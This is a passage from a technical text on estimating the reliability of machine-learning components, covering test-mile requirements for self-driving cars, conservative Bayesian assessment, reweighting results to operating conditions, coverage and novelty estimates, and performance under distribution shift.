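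### Road miles

Road vehicles have a less demanding benchmark, because people crash fairly often. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match that rate. This is 3/p again. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

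Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer, because the testers have to distinguish two similar rates. If the cars' true death rate is 20% lower, they must drive 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of demonstrating it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If it is 5% lower, they must drive 215 billion miles for an 80% chance.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters little for the 5-billion-mile estimate, because Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would have about 43 deaths over that distance. It does not apply to the 275-million-mile estimate, which they derive without the normal distribution.

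A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, it would take 14 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock give for estimating the death rate to within 20%. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size is a product on sale, and its passengers and the people around it bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Robotaxi operators' crash records are evidence of this kind, gathered after deployment.

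Less severe outcomes are much easier to measure. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million injury-free miles are enough, and RAND's fleet could drive them in two months. But a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate, since a car might avoid most minor collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

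None of these calculations accounts for careful design. An assessor who has studied a system's safeguards may have good reason to expect few failures, and Bayesian inference can include that expectation. The assessor expresses it as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates the distribution with the test results. But few people can justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces no failures, the details they make up can determine the result.

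Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for what they can justify. It then considers every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs and reports the result from the least favourable one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. Let X be the car's unknown probability of a fatal failure per mile. The assessor states a prior confidence θ that X is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which X cannot lie, since a tyre can always burst. After n miles without a failure, the assessor can claim that X is no higher than a limit p, where p is greater than ε, with a confidence of at least

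θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula comes from a prior that puts all its weight on two values. It places probability θ at exactly ε, where the car only just meets the goal, and the rest just above p, where the car misses the limit by so little that testing can hardly detect it. Any other prior consistent with the same beliefs would give the assessor at least as much confidence.

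For 95% confidence, the assessor can solve for the length of the test:

n ≈ ln[0.95(1 − θ) / 0.05θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set the limit, p, at the human death rate and the goal, ε, at a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The table uses the same formula for the sign detector, again with a goal a hundred times stricter than the limit.

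| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Signs without a failure | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26,000 | 476 million |
| 50% | 14,900 | 273 million |
| 90% | 3,800 | 69 million |
| 95% | none | none |

An assessor who starts with even odds that the system meets the requirement needs almost exactly as much testing as the 3/p rule demands. One who starts at 95% already has the required confidence and needs no test. For one who starts at 90%, the test adds little, because most of the final confidence was already there. A sign detector whose failure rate is right at the limit would still pass a test of 3,800 approaches 47% of the time.

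So the 90% needs strong support. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor ask what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of safety faults after long service. Simulation without failures could raise the figure, as could verification of a simple safety monitor that contains no machine learning. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) propose obtaining such prior knowledge from tests of how robust the network is around individual inputs.

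A track record alone is unlikely to be enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, after n successes in n projects, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next project a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, so eight successes would justify 90%. But a success here means a car with about one death in nine billion miles, and confirming each one would take over 27 billion miles by the 3/p rule. Zhao and colleagues say that people can reasonably argue for beliefs of this form, though not necessarily for a goal as strict as the one in their example. The sign detector's goal of 2×10⁻⁶ would be easier to argue for, but it still needs an argument.

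### What one failure costs

A single failure can undo most of the benefit of a favourable prior. Suppose the assessor of the sign detector is 90% confident in the goal and sets the floor at 10⁻⁸. One failure raises the requirement from 3,800 approaches to about 53,000, more than twice the classical requirement. The least favourable prior now assumes that a detector that meets the goal is close to the floor, where a failure would be extremely unlikely, so the failure is strong evidence that the detector does not meet the goal. The requirement also now depends on the floor, which hardly mattered before. For road vehicles, Zhao and colleagues find that after 43 deaths their method requires 79 billion miles to support a claim for which RAND's method requires 5 billion.

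Salako and Muhammad extend the method to estimate how likely the system is to handle the next m demands without failing, which is closer to a user's mission. They allow for any number of past failures, and let the assessor divide the range of possible failure probabilities into bands and state a confidence for each. In one example, the assessor wants a 99% chance that the software handles the next 46 demands without failing. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. If the assessor keeps only the total probability that the uniform prior gives each of three bands, and assumes the worst within each band, the requirement is 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads its weight within the bands, and few assessors could defend that spread.

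They also find that a claim can become impossible to support. For the 46 demands, the software's failure probability must be below about 2.2×10⁻⁴. If the second-lowest band extends above that value, then after one failure the worst case puts that band's weight at its upper edge, where the software is not good enough, and no amount of further success can move it. Anyone planning such an assessment should check before testing begins that the stated beliefs use bands narrow enough for the claim to remain supportable after a failure.

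The least favourable prior for confidence in a limit differs from the one for the expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who uses one in place of the other will be too optimistic.

### When the assumptions fail

All these counts assume independent trials. Suppose the 15,000 approaches consist of 1,000 distinct situations, each recorded 15 times with the same outcome. The testers then have only 1,000 trials, which support a limit of 0.003, or 15 times what the user can accept. Conservative methods can also account for doubts about independence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops one such method, and Salako and Muhammad report from related work that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

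The system also has to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is to run the repaired software for a long time. Retraining a network raises the same doubt about all of its outputs. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing a new version needs, given the old version's record and how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old car has completed its 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new car is at least as safe, it needs no more driving. With 99% confidence, the new car must drive 19 million miles without a death. With 80% confidence, it must drive 170 million, far more than the old car needed, because the assessor had a strong argument that the old car met its goal but knows about the new one only by comparison.

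Finally, the test has to match the user's operational profile. Suppose 1% of the 15,000 approaches took place in fog. Those 150 successes show only that the detector fails on fewer than about 2% of signs in fog. At an airport with fog on one approach in five, the detector could fail on 0.4% of all signs, 20 times the limit. If testers have enough data for each condition, they can partly correct for this by splitting the results by condition and weighting them to match the user's profile. Moving to another city raises the same problem as moving to another version, and Zhao and colleagues use the same calculation for both.

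### Modest limits and shared burdens

Many users don't need a target as strict as 10⁻⁹. The search team wanted to miss no more than one rucksack in a thousand, which it could test by hiding rucksacks and running 3,000 searches. If the mine-clearance commander wants a 99% chance of finding every mine in a lane, about 300 practice lanes without a miss are enough. For a farm vehicle that may fail once in 1,000 miles, Zhao and colleagues need fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles if they start with 90% confidence that it meets a goal ten times stricter. Littlewood and Strigini argue that because human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, a moderately dependable robot might already reduce the risk to patients.

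For stricter limits, engineers can try to require less reliability from the learned component. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure. Suppose a function is allowed to fail once in a billion hours, and its learned component fails once in 10,000. A monitor that catches all but one in 100,000 of those failures would bring the function within its limit, and testers can demonstrate the component's failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour in 30,000 hours.

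The monitor then becomes the hard part to test. To show that it misses no more than one failure in 100,000, testers need to see it catch 300,000 failures of the learned component without missing any. If these occur naturally, at one every 10,000 hours, the test will take three billion hours, the same as before. Testers can save time by provoking failures, but then they have to argue that those failures resemble the natural ones. Or they can make the monitor simple enough to verify by proof, and use the test hours to check the proof's assumptions.

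## Adjusting test results to the user's operating conditions

A test score can still be useful to someone whose conditions differ from those of the test, provided the testers recorded the conditions. They group the test cases by condition, work out the failure rate in each group, and weight each rate by how often the user meets that condition:

P(failure) = Σ pₖ · fₖ

Here fₖ is the failure rate in condition k, and pₖ is the share of the user's demands that occur in it. This calculation gave the earlier figure of 81% for a search team that works mostly at dusk. It is Pai's sum over all inputs, with the inputs grouped by condition. The grouping works only if the test cases in each group resemble the ones the user will meet. If the testers flew at dusk over grass and the user flies at dusk over rocks, the dusk figure may be wrong for that user.

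*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends reweighting existing results in this way, because labelling old test cases more precisely is easier than building a new representative test set.

The mix of tasks can affect reliability as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares users for whom the harder set makes up 10%, 51.7% or 90% of the work. Weighting the two scores by these shares gives expected accuracies of 87%, 72% and 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed more evenly on the two sets, so its reliability depended much less on the mix. But *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that these mixes were illustrative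 and had not been measured. It adds that deployment records are an imperfect source for measuring the mix because they may contain few examples of important tasks.

A user with only a short log of past missions can at least put a range on each share. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this with the imprecise Dirichlet model, which uses many possible prior beliefs about the mix instead of one. If m of M logged demands fall in a condition, its expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight of the prior belief. If s is 2 and one of 100 logged flights took place in fog, the expected share of fog is between 1% and 2.9%. Even if none of the flights had been in fog, the upper figure would be 2%, so the user could not drop fog from the sum.

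### A detector in rain and fog

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) apply the method to a detector for road vehicles. They intend the method for field data, which a manufacturer could collect by running a detector in "shadow mode", where its outputs have no effect on the vehicle, but their experiment uses a public data set. They trained a YOLOv12 network, which draws boxes around objects in images, on images from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. They then ran it on 10,000 other images from the collection, labelled by weather and time of day, and counted each person in an image as one trial. The detector found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, a pooled recall of 0.653.

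For each condition, they estimate recall as (found + 1) / (found + missed + 2), which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts. The table gives three of their estimates, along with invented mixes of conditions for two users, a delivery firm in a dry city and the operator of an early-morning and late-night shuttle on a foggy coast.

| Condition | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Delivery firm | Coastal shuttle |
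|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 90% | 30% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 9% | 40% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 1% | 30% |
| **Recall for this user** | | | | **0.64** | **0.50** |

The delivery firm can expect a recall close to the pooled score, but the shuttle's detector will miss half the people in its images. The percentages have to be shares of the people each vehicle encounters, because recall is calculated per person. Shares of driving time would give too much weight to rainy nights if few people are out walking then.

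The estimate of recall in fog is based on only 22 people in the test images. On Herd and colleagues' assumptions, the true recall in fog could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. Across that range, the shuttle's overall recall varies from 46% to 56%, while the delivery firm's varies by less than half a percentage point. The shuttle operator therefore needs more foggy images, but the delivery firm doesn't. The range is too narrow if several of the 22 people appeared in the same image, since the detector would tend to miss them together.

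Herd and colleagues recommend improving the model for conditions where recall is low and data are plentiful, and testing more where recall looks adequate but data are scarce. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, which is odd because even the top of the plausible range for recall there is far below the pooled score. Their advice to restrict use in such fog or collect more data first still makes sense.

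They also recombine the conditions in the data set's own proportions. The expected recall is still 0.653, but the uncertainty is 21 times as high as in the pooled estimate. For other classes of object, it is 15 to 25 times as high. The pooled estimate ignores both the shortage of data in rare conditions and the uncertainty about how often each condition occurs. Because their measure of uncertainty is roughly 2 divided by the number of observations, the recombined estimate is about as precise as one from 1,150 people instead of 24,650. The margin of error grows from about 0.6 percentage points either way to about 2.8.

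When data are very scarce, the estimate is a poor measure of the detector's performance. For example, the test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The formula still gives a recall of one third, entirely because of the imaginary success it adds. Changing the prior belief from pessimistic to optimistic raises the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 0.22 to 0.28, but hardly changes the estimate for clear days.

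Wrong labels can do more damage. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day results into the fog group to simulate a faulty weather classifier, and the fog estimate rose. They conclude that such mistakes mainly make the method behave like a pooled estimate, without making it overconfident. By their formula, however, moving 1% of the clear-day results, about 42 people, would double the fog estimate to 0.51 and cut its uncertainty by nearly two-thirds. The shuttle operator would see an estimate that is too optimistic and looks better supported than it is.

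When it is unclear what the weather was during a test, the method can divide the result between conditions. If there is an 80% chance that it was raining, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. This helps if the probabilities are accurate.

### Dividing the input space into cells

Grouping test cases by more conditions would make the cases within each group more alike, but each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of groups. Ten conditions produce 1,024 groups and 20 produce more than a million, most of them with no data. Dong and colleagues instead divide the inputs by their numerical values and fill the gaps by generating new test cases around existing ones. Their method extends the one in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021).

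They demonstrate it on a problem posed by Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to assign each point in a unit square to one of two classes. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights.

First, they divide the square into cells small enough for every point in a cell to have the same correct label. The closest two points with different labels are about 0.004013 apart, so they make each cell 0.004 wide, which gives 62,500 cells (250 × 250).

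They then estimate how often an input falls in each cell using kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over every data point and adds up the bumps. This assumes that the data reflect the user's operational profile. Training data often don't, because developers collect similar numbers of examples for each class. Users can instead use raw data from their own operations, which don't need labels for this step.

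The third step is to estimate the chance of failure in each cell by running the network on random points inside it and counting the wrong answers. If the cell contains a labelled data point, that point supplies the correct label. If it contains points with different labels, the method assumes that the network always fails there. If the cell has no data points, the network's most common answer counts as correct.

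Finally, they multiply each cell's chance of failure by its share of the inputs and add up the results. For the Siemens problem, this gives an estimated 0.49% chance of misclassifying the next point, compared with 0.30% from a plain average over the cells. The weighted figure is higher because the network makes most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common.

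The same network got 1.8% of the test points wrong, nearly four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues take the low average error per cell as a sign that the network is robust, but if the test points came from the same profile, the two figures estimate the same quantity and should roughly agree. The rule for empty cells may explain part of the gap. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the rule treats its wrong answer as the correct label and counts the cell as error-free. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule depends on a strong assumption if such regions exist. The smoothing may also contribute, because the bumps are about 50 cells wide and can shift weight away from the boundary.

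The paper's upper confidence bound, 0.4899%, accounts only for sampling error in the two estimates for each cell, not for such problems. The bound follows from the paper's table only if the figures listed as variances are standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

### From points to photographs

The number of cells becomes unmanageable for images. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and splitting the range of each in half would give 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest testing only enough of the most common cells to cover, say, 99% of the inputs, and assuming that the network fails in the rest. This is cautious, but it adds one percentage point to the failure probability, which is 50 times the sign detector's total allowance.

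Both versions of the method therefore use a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, 8 for handwritten digits and 16 for small photographs. They estimate the profile from these numbers, then test the classifier on slightly altered copies of a limited selection of images. The 2021 version selects the most common cells, while the later one draws a random sample and weights it.

| Images | Test error | Estimated failure, 2021 version | Estimated failure, later version |
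|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.047% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8.5% | 23.4% | 31.5% |

The networks in the two versions have almost identical test errors, yet the estimated failure rate for the digit classifier fell from one in 27 images to one in 2,100. A user could not tell from these results which rate is right. An assessor who relied on such a figure would have to justify the compression, the selection of cells and the size of the alterations, because each can change the estimate.

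The alterations also change which network looks better. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images modified to cause errors, raised the photograph classifier's test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered its estimated failure rate from 31.5% to 9.7%. The failure rates are the relevant comparison only if the user's images vary as the method assumes, with every small change to the pixels equally likely, but real changes in light or weather follow other patterns.

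Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training had mixed effects on robots' object recognition. It improved the estimated reliability of an underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects in a simulated tank. On a real ground vehicle that had to recognise five traffic signs, it cut average precision, a combined measure of misses and false alarms, from 0.99 to 0.80. For one-way signs, average precision fell to 0.52. The reliability estimates suggested that the loss of accuracy could outweigh the gain in robustness.

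The best check comes from a medical tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The tool is a decision tree with only 11 inputs, so the sampling method's estimate could be compared with a direct count from 100,000 random samples, and the two agreed. This supports the method on a small problem, but it doesn't test the profile or the labels, which cause most of the difficulty with images.

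### Combinations missing from the data

Reweighting cannot help with a condition that has no test cases, so testers also need to know which conditions are missing. Single conditions are easy to check, but failures often occur only when several are present at once. In *Assured Autonomy*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Kuhn cites a car whose sensors missed signs and pedestrians because of the combination of the car's angle, the rain and the direction of the sun.

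Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations of factor values that a data set contains. Kuhn's example has four tests and four yes-or-no factors, which could be fog, dusk, rain and oncoming headlights. One test has none of them, one has dusk and rain, one has fog and headlights, and one has everything except fog. Each of the six pairs of factors can take four combinations of values, for a total of 24. The tests include 19 of these, so coverage is 0.79. Testers can then collect data for the five missing combinations, which include fog at dusk and fog with rain.

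For a particular user, it is more useful to compare the data with the field. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure for this, set difference coverage:

share of unfamiliar combinations = |F \ D| / |F|

F is the set of combinations that occur in the field, D is the set that occurs in the training data, and F \ D contains those that occur in the field but not in the training data.

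Kuhn uses the measure to explain a puzzling result with models that detect aircraft in satellite images. A model trained on 21,151 images of Southern California did worse on Northern California, but a model trained on 10,849 images of Northern California did not do worse on the south. The researchers described each image by 12 features, each divided into three ranges of values. The southern images lacked 12% of the pairs of values found in the north, while the northern images lacked only 2% of the southern pairs, so the smaller northern set prepared a model better for the other region.

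This is one case, and the explanation came after the result. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes earlier findings that the usefulness of such measures depends heavily on the data set. Checking pairs can also miss a gap that involves three features. Checking triples could catch it, but 12 features with three ranges each give 5,940 triples, compared with 594 pairs.

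Kuhn also assumes that the code works for any combination that has been tested, which is too generous for a learned model. Herd and colleagues' data include fog at dawn or dusk, so that combination counts as covered, but the detector missed 17 of the 22 people in those conditions. Coverage also doesn't account for how often a combination occurs. A missing pair might turn up in half of a user's missions or in one in a million. According to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), testers could reach 100% coverage and still not know the chance of a crash per mile.

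### The chance of meeting something new

Good–Turing estimation supplies a probability for situations that have not yet occurred. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), it dates from Good and Turing's work on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Suppose an airline logs 2,000 approaches to No Entry signs and sorts them into types of situation, and 12 of the types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next approach will be of a new type is

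N₁ / n = 12 / 2,000 = 0.6%

where N₁ is the number of types that appear once and n is the number of approaches. To see why, pick any approach in the log and imagine that it had come last. It would have been new at that point only if no other approach in the log was of the same type, which is true of 12 approaches in 2,000.

A new type of situation does not necessarily cause a failure. If the airline cautiously assumes that it always does, new types alone contribute 0.6% to the failure probability, which is 30 times the sign detector's limit of 2×10⁻⁴. To bring this contribution within the limit, the airline would need a log of 15,000 approaches, the same number the 3/p rule requires, in which no more than three types appear only once.

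Types that appear only once or twice are hardly better tested than new ones. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to all types with fewer observations than a chosen minimum. Suppose ten further types in the log appear twice and eight appear three times. The general Good–Turing formula then gives a chance of (12 + 2×10 + 3×8) / 2,000, or 2.8%, that the next approach belongs to a type with fewer than three entries. The airline could have the crew make the decision in those situations, if the system can recognise them.

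The result depends on how finely the airline sorts its log. If every distinct image is a type, almost every type appears once, and the estimated chance of encountering a new type is close to 100%. If the only types are day and night, the estimate drops to zero as soon as each has appeared twice. The types should separate situations that the detector might handle differently, and somebody has to judge which those are. The log also has to represent future operations. A log from one summer can give a sound estimate for the rest of that summer, but not for operations in snow.

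### Factors nobody recorded

Combinatorial coverage requires a list of factors in advance. Good–Turing estimation is more flexible, because someone who notices an unanticipated vehicle in the log can enter it as a new type. But neither method can account for a factor that nobody recorded.

Herd and colleagues mention that their conditions do not distinguish dark clothing at night. Suppose that on rainy nights a detector finds 70% of people in light clothing and 10% of people in dark clothing. If one person in five wears dark clothing, the detector's recall is 58%, which matches Herd and colleagues' estimate for rainy nights. In a town where three people in five wear dark clothing, its recall is 34%. If the testers recorded only the weather and the time of day, the town's log would contain no unfamiliar combinations or new types, and reweighting would still give 58%.

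Testers can look for such factors by checking what the misses within one condition have in common. This can work only for factors that varied during the tests. If everyone in the rainy-night images had worn light clothing, the testers would have measured a recall of 70% and could not have learned from the misses that clothing affects recall. A novelty detector might still detect the change in clothing once the system is in use.

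## Experiments that change the inputs

Testers who suspect that dark clothing hides people from a detector can make their own test images instead of waiting for suitable ones to turn up. They can film one person at the same spot on the same night, first in a light coat and then in a dark one, and run the same detector on both films. If the detector misses the person more often in the dark coat, the coat is the cause, because the testers changed nothing else.

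Comparing groups of existing images gives weaker evidence of a cause than changing the inputs does. Herd and colleagues' detector missed most people in fog at dawn or dusk, but the poor light may have contributed as much as the fog. Users who only want to predict recall in those conditions don't need to separate the two effects, but users who have fog at noon or are considering brighter lights do.

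*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of fog. Testers run a drone detector on clear videos and on copies with simulated fog at ten densities. The drones stay in the same place in every copy, so the boxes that people drew around them in the clear videos remain correct. Testers can plot performance against fog density separately for small, medium and large drones. A user can read off the density at which the detector stops being good enough, provided someone has matched the simulated densities to real visibility. The experiment scores single frames, so it doesn't show whether misses cluster in time.

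Rescue teams have had less test evidence to rely on. According to *AegisBench* (2026), the closest earlier test for finding people in drone images added fog, snow, ice and motion blur to one set of images but did not calibrate their severity.

### Seventy-five versions of ImageNet

Many such experiments follow a design by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and pixelation, to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. For each kind, they added up a network's error rates E over the five levels and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image network:

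corruption error = Σ E(network, level) / Σ E(AlexNet, level)

The average over the 15 kinds is the network's mean corruption error. ResNet-50, a later network, made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%), but its mean corruption error was only 23% lower. Its error rate on photographs blurred as if by frosted glass was only 11% lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much each network's error rate rose between clean and corrupted photographs, and found the newer networks no more robust than AlexNet by this measure.

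They define robustness as an average over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world, but their benchmark weights all corruptions equally. A mountain rescue team that often flies in fog and never encounters pixelation would have to reweight the results, because the experiment measures how fog affects a network but not how often fog occurs.

A second set of images contains short sequences in which the picture changes very slightly from frame to frame, such as by tilting or getting brighter. Hendrycks and Dietterich counted how often a network's answer changed between frames and found that networks were surprisingly unstable. This measure is useful for assessing a component that counts detections in twelve successive images, although a stable network can still be wrong in every frame.

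### Rebuilding the test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to reproduce the original ImageNet test set as closely as possible. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. Every network did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, while chance could explain a difference of about one point. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

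An obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent a decade tuning their networks to the old test set. In that case, the latest networks should have gained little on the new one. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and the new scores followed a line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Each point gained on the old test set was therefore worth slightly more than a point on the new one.

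Recht and colleagues traced much of the drop to how they selected photographs. Workers looked at a grid of candidates and picked those that showed a given object, such as a bucket. When Recht and colleagues chose photographs that workers had picked about as often as the original ones, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. It fell by 3.2 points when they used photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, and rose by 2.1 points when they used the most frequently picked photographs. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source.

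Even the matched set was harder than its makers realised. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured again how often workers picked each photograph and corrected for a statistical bias. A photograph may be picked by eight workers out of ten partly by chance, and if most candidates are poor, many of those that seem good enough will have got their high score that way. After the correction, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained, so the networks were less fragile than they first appeared. But a careful team trying to match a set of photographs still misjudged their difficulty by enough to change accuracy by about eight points, which is a warning to anyone who claims that test data match a user's conditions.

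### New hospitals, cameras and regions

Users usually face larger changes in the data than those in a rebuilt test set. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with data from different places, times or groups of people. The table gives its results for five of them.

| Task | What is new | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
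| Identifying animals in automatic photographs | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding heads of wheat | Growing region | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Years (worst region) | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Completing computer code | Software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |

All scores are out of 100. They are accuracies, except for the animal scores, which combine misses and false alarms for each species.

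A lower score on new data can mean the new data are harder for any network. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, so the heads are harder to tell apart. To rule this out, Koh and colleagues trained a second wheat network on a mixture that included the new region, and tested both networks on the same new images. The 13.7-point gap between their scores therefore comes from what the first network had not seen in training. They did the same for satellite images. For tumours, they compared one network's results on familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, so harder slides could account for some of the 22.9-point gap.

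They included only datasets with large drops. They considered BDD100K, the driving images that Herd and colleagues used, but left it out because moving between locations did not reduce performance appreciably. The table is therefore weak evidence of how often a new location will reduce performance.

Koh and colleagues tried three training methods that use information about where each example came from, but none solved the problem. At the new hospital, the best reached 68.4% accuracy, slightly worse than ordinary training. For detecting abusive online comments, the methods raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 56% to as much as 70%, still well below the overall average of 92%.

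### The accuracy line

The straight-line relationship in Recht and colleagues' results turned out to be fairly common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many types and compared their accuracy on familiar and new data. They measured how well a straight line fit the results using R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for.

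| Familiar data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Computed fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs | New cameras, networks with earlier training on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs | New cameras, networks without it | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue images | New hospital | No clear line |

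Where the linear relationship holds, it gives some reason to use laboratory scores. Suppose an analyst has scored several older networks on both last decade's satellite images and this year's. The analyst can fit a line to those scores and use it to predict a new network's score on this year's images from its score on the old ones. The network that scores best on the old images will usually also score best on the new ones.

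Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how a line could arise. Each network has a skill s and each image has a difficulty, and the network is more likely to be right the more its skill exceeds the difficulty. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A new test set has a different μ and σ, so every network's score shifts in a predictable way. The scores lie on a straight line once Φ is undone, which is also the scale Miller and colleagues used.

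The model implies that harder images raise a more accurate network's error rate by a larger factor, which is a concern for safety. Suppose σ is 1 and the new images are half a unit harder. A network's accuracy then falls from 85.6% to 76.0%, and a better network's from 96.1% to 92.1%. The better network loses fewer percentage points, but its error rate doubles, while the other's rises by two-thirds. A component that failed on 2 in 10,000 old cases, the limit for the sign detector, would fail on about 7 in 10,000 new ones. Recht and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern. The best network's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest one's rose from 14.4% to 26.9%. Nobody has shown that the line continues to failure rates as low as 2 in 10,000, and testing this would take as many trials as measuring the failure rate directly.

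Fitting the line normally requires correct labels for some of the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids this by measuring how often two networks give the same answer, which a user can do on unlabelled images. This agreement also follows a line, closely related to the accuracy line. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested a range of methods for predicting accuracy on new data and found that they failed when the groups in the data involved strong spurious correlations, such as a background that usually goes with one label.

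The simple model assumes that an image that is hard for one network is hard for all of them. The line may not hold when this assumption is false. If one network has learned to use the colour of the stain on a tissue slide and another the shape of the cells, the first will do badly at a hospital with a different stain, while the second will hardly be affected. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Large differences remained even after they averaged each network's results over ten training runs.

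The relationship can even reverse. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*). Developers who choose by the familiar score will then miss the models that do best on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause the reversal. A user should check the relationship with several models on data from the actual site before relying on it.

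### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even networks from the same training process can behave differently on new data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ImageNet, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, so one copy could easily score 15% and another 25%. There was almost no relationship between a copy's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on pixelated ones.

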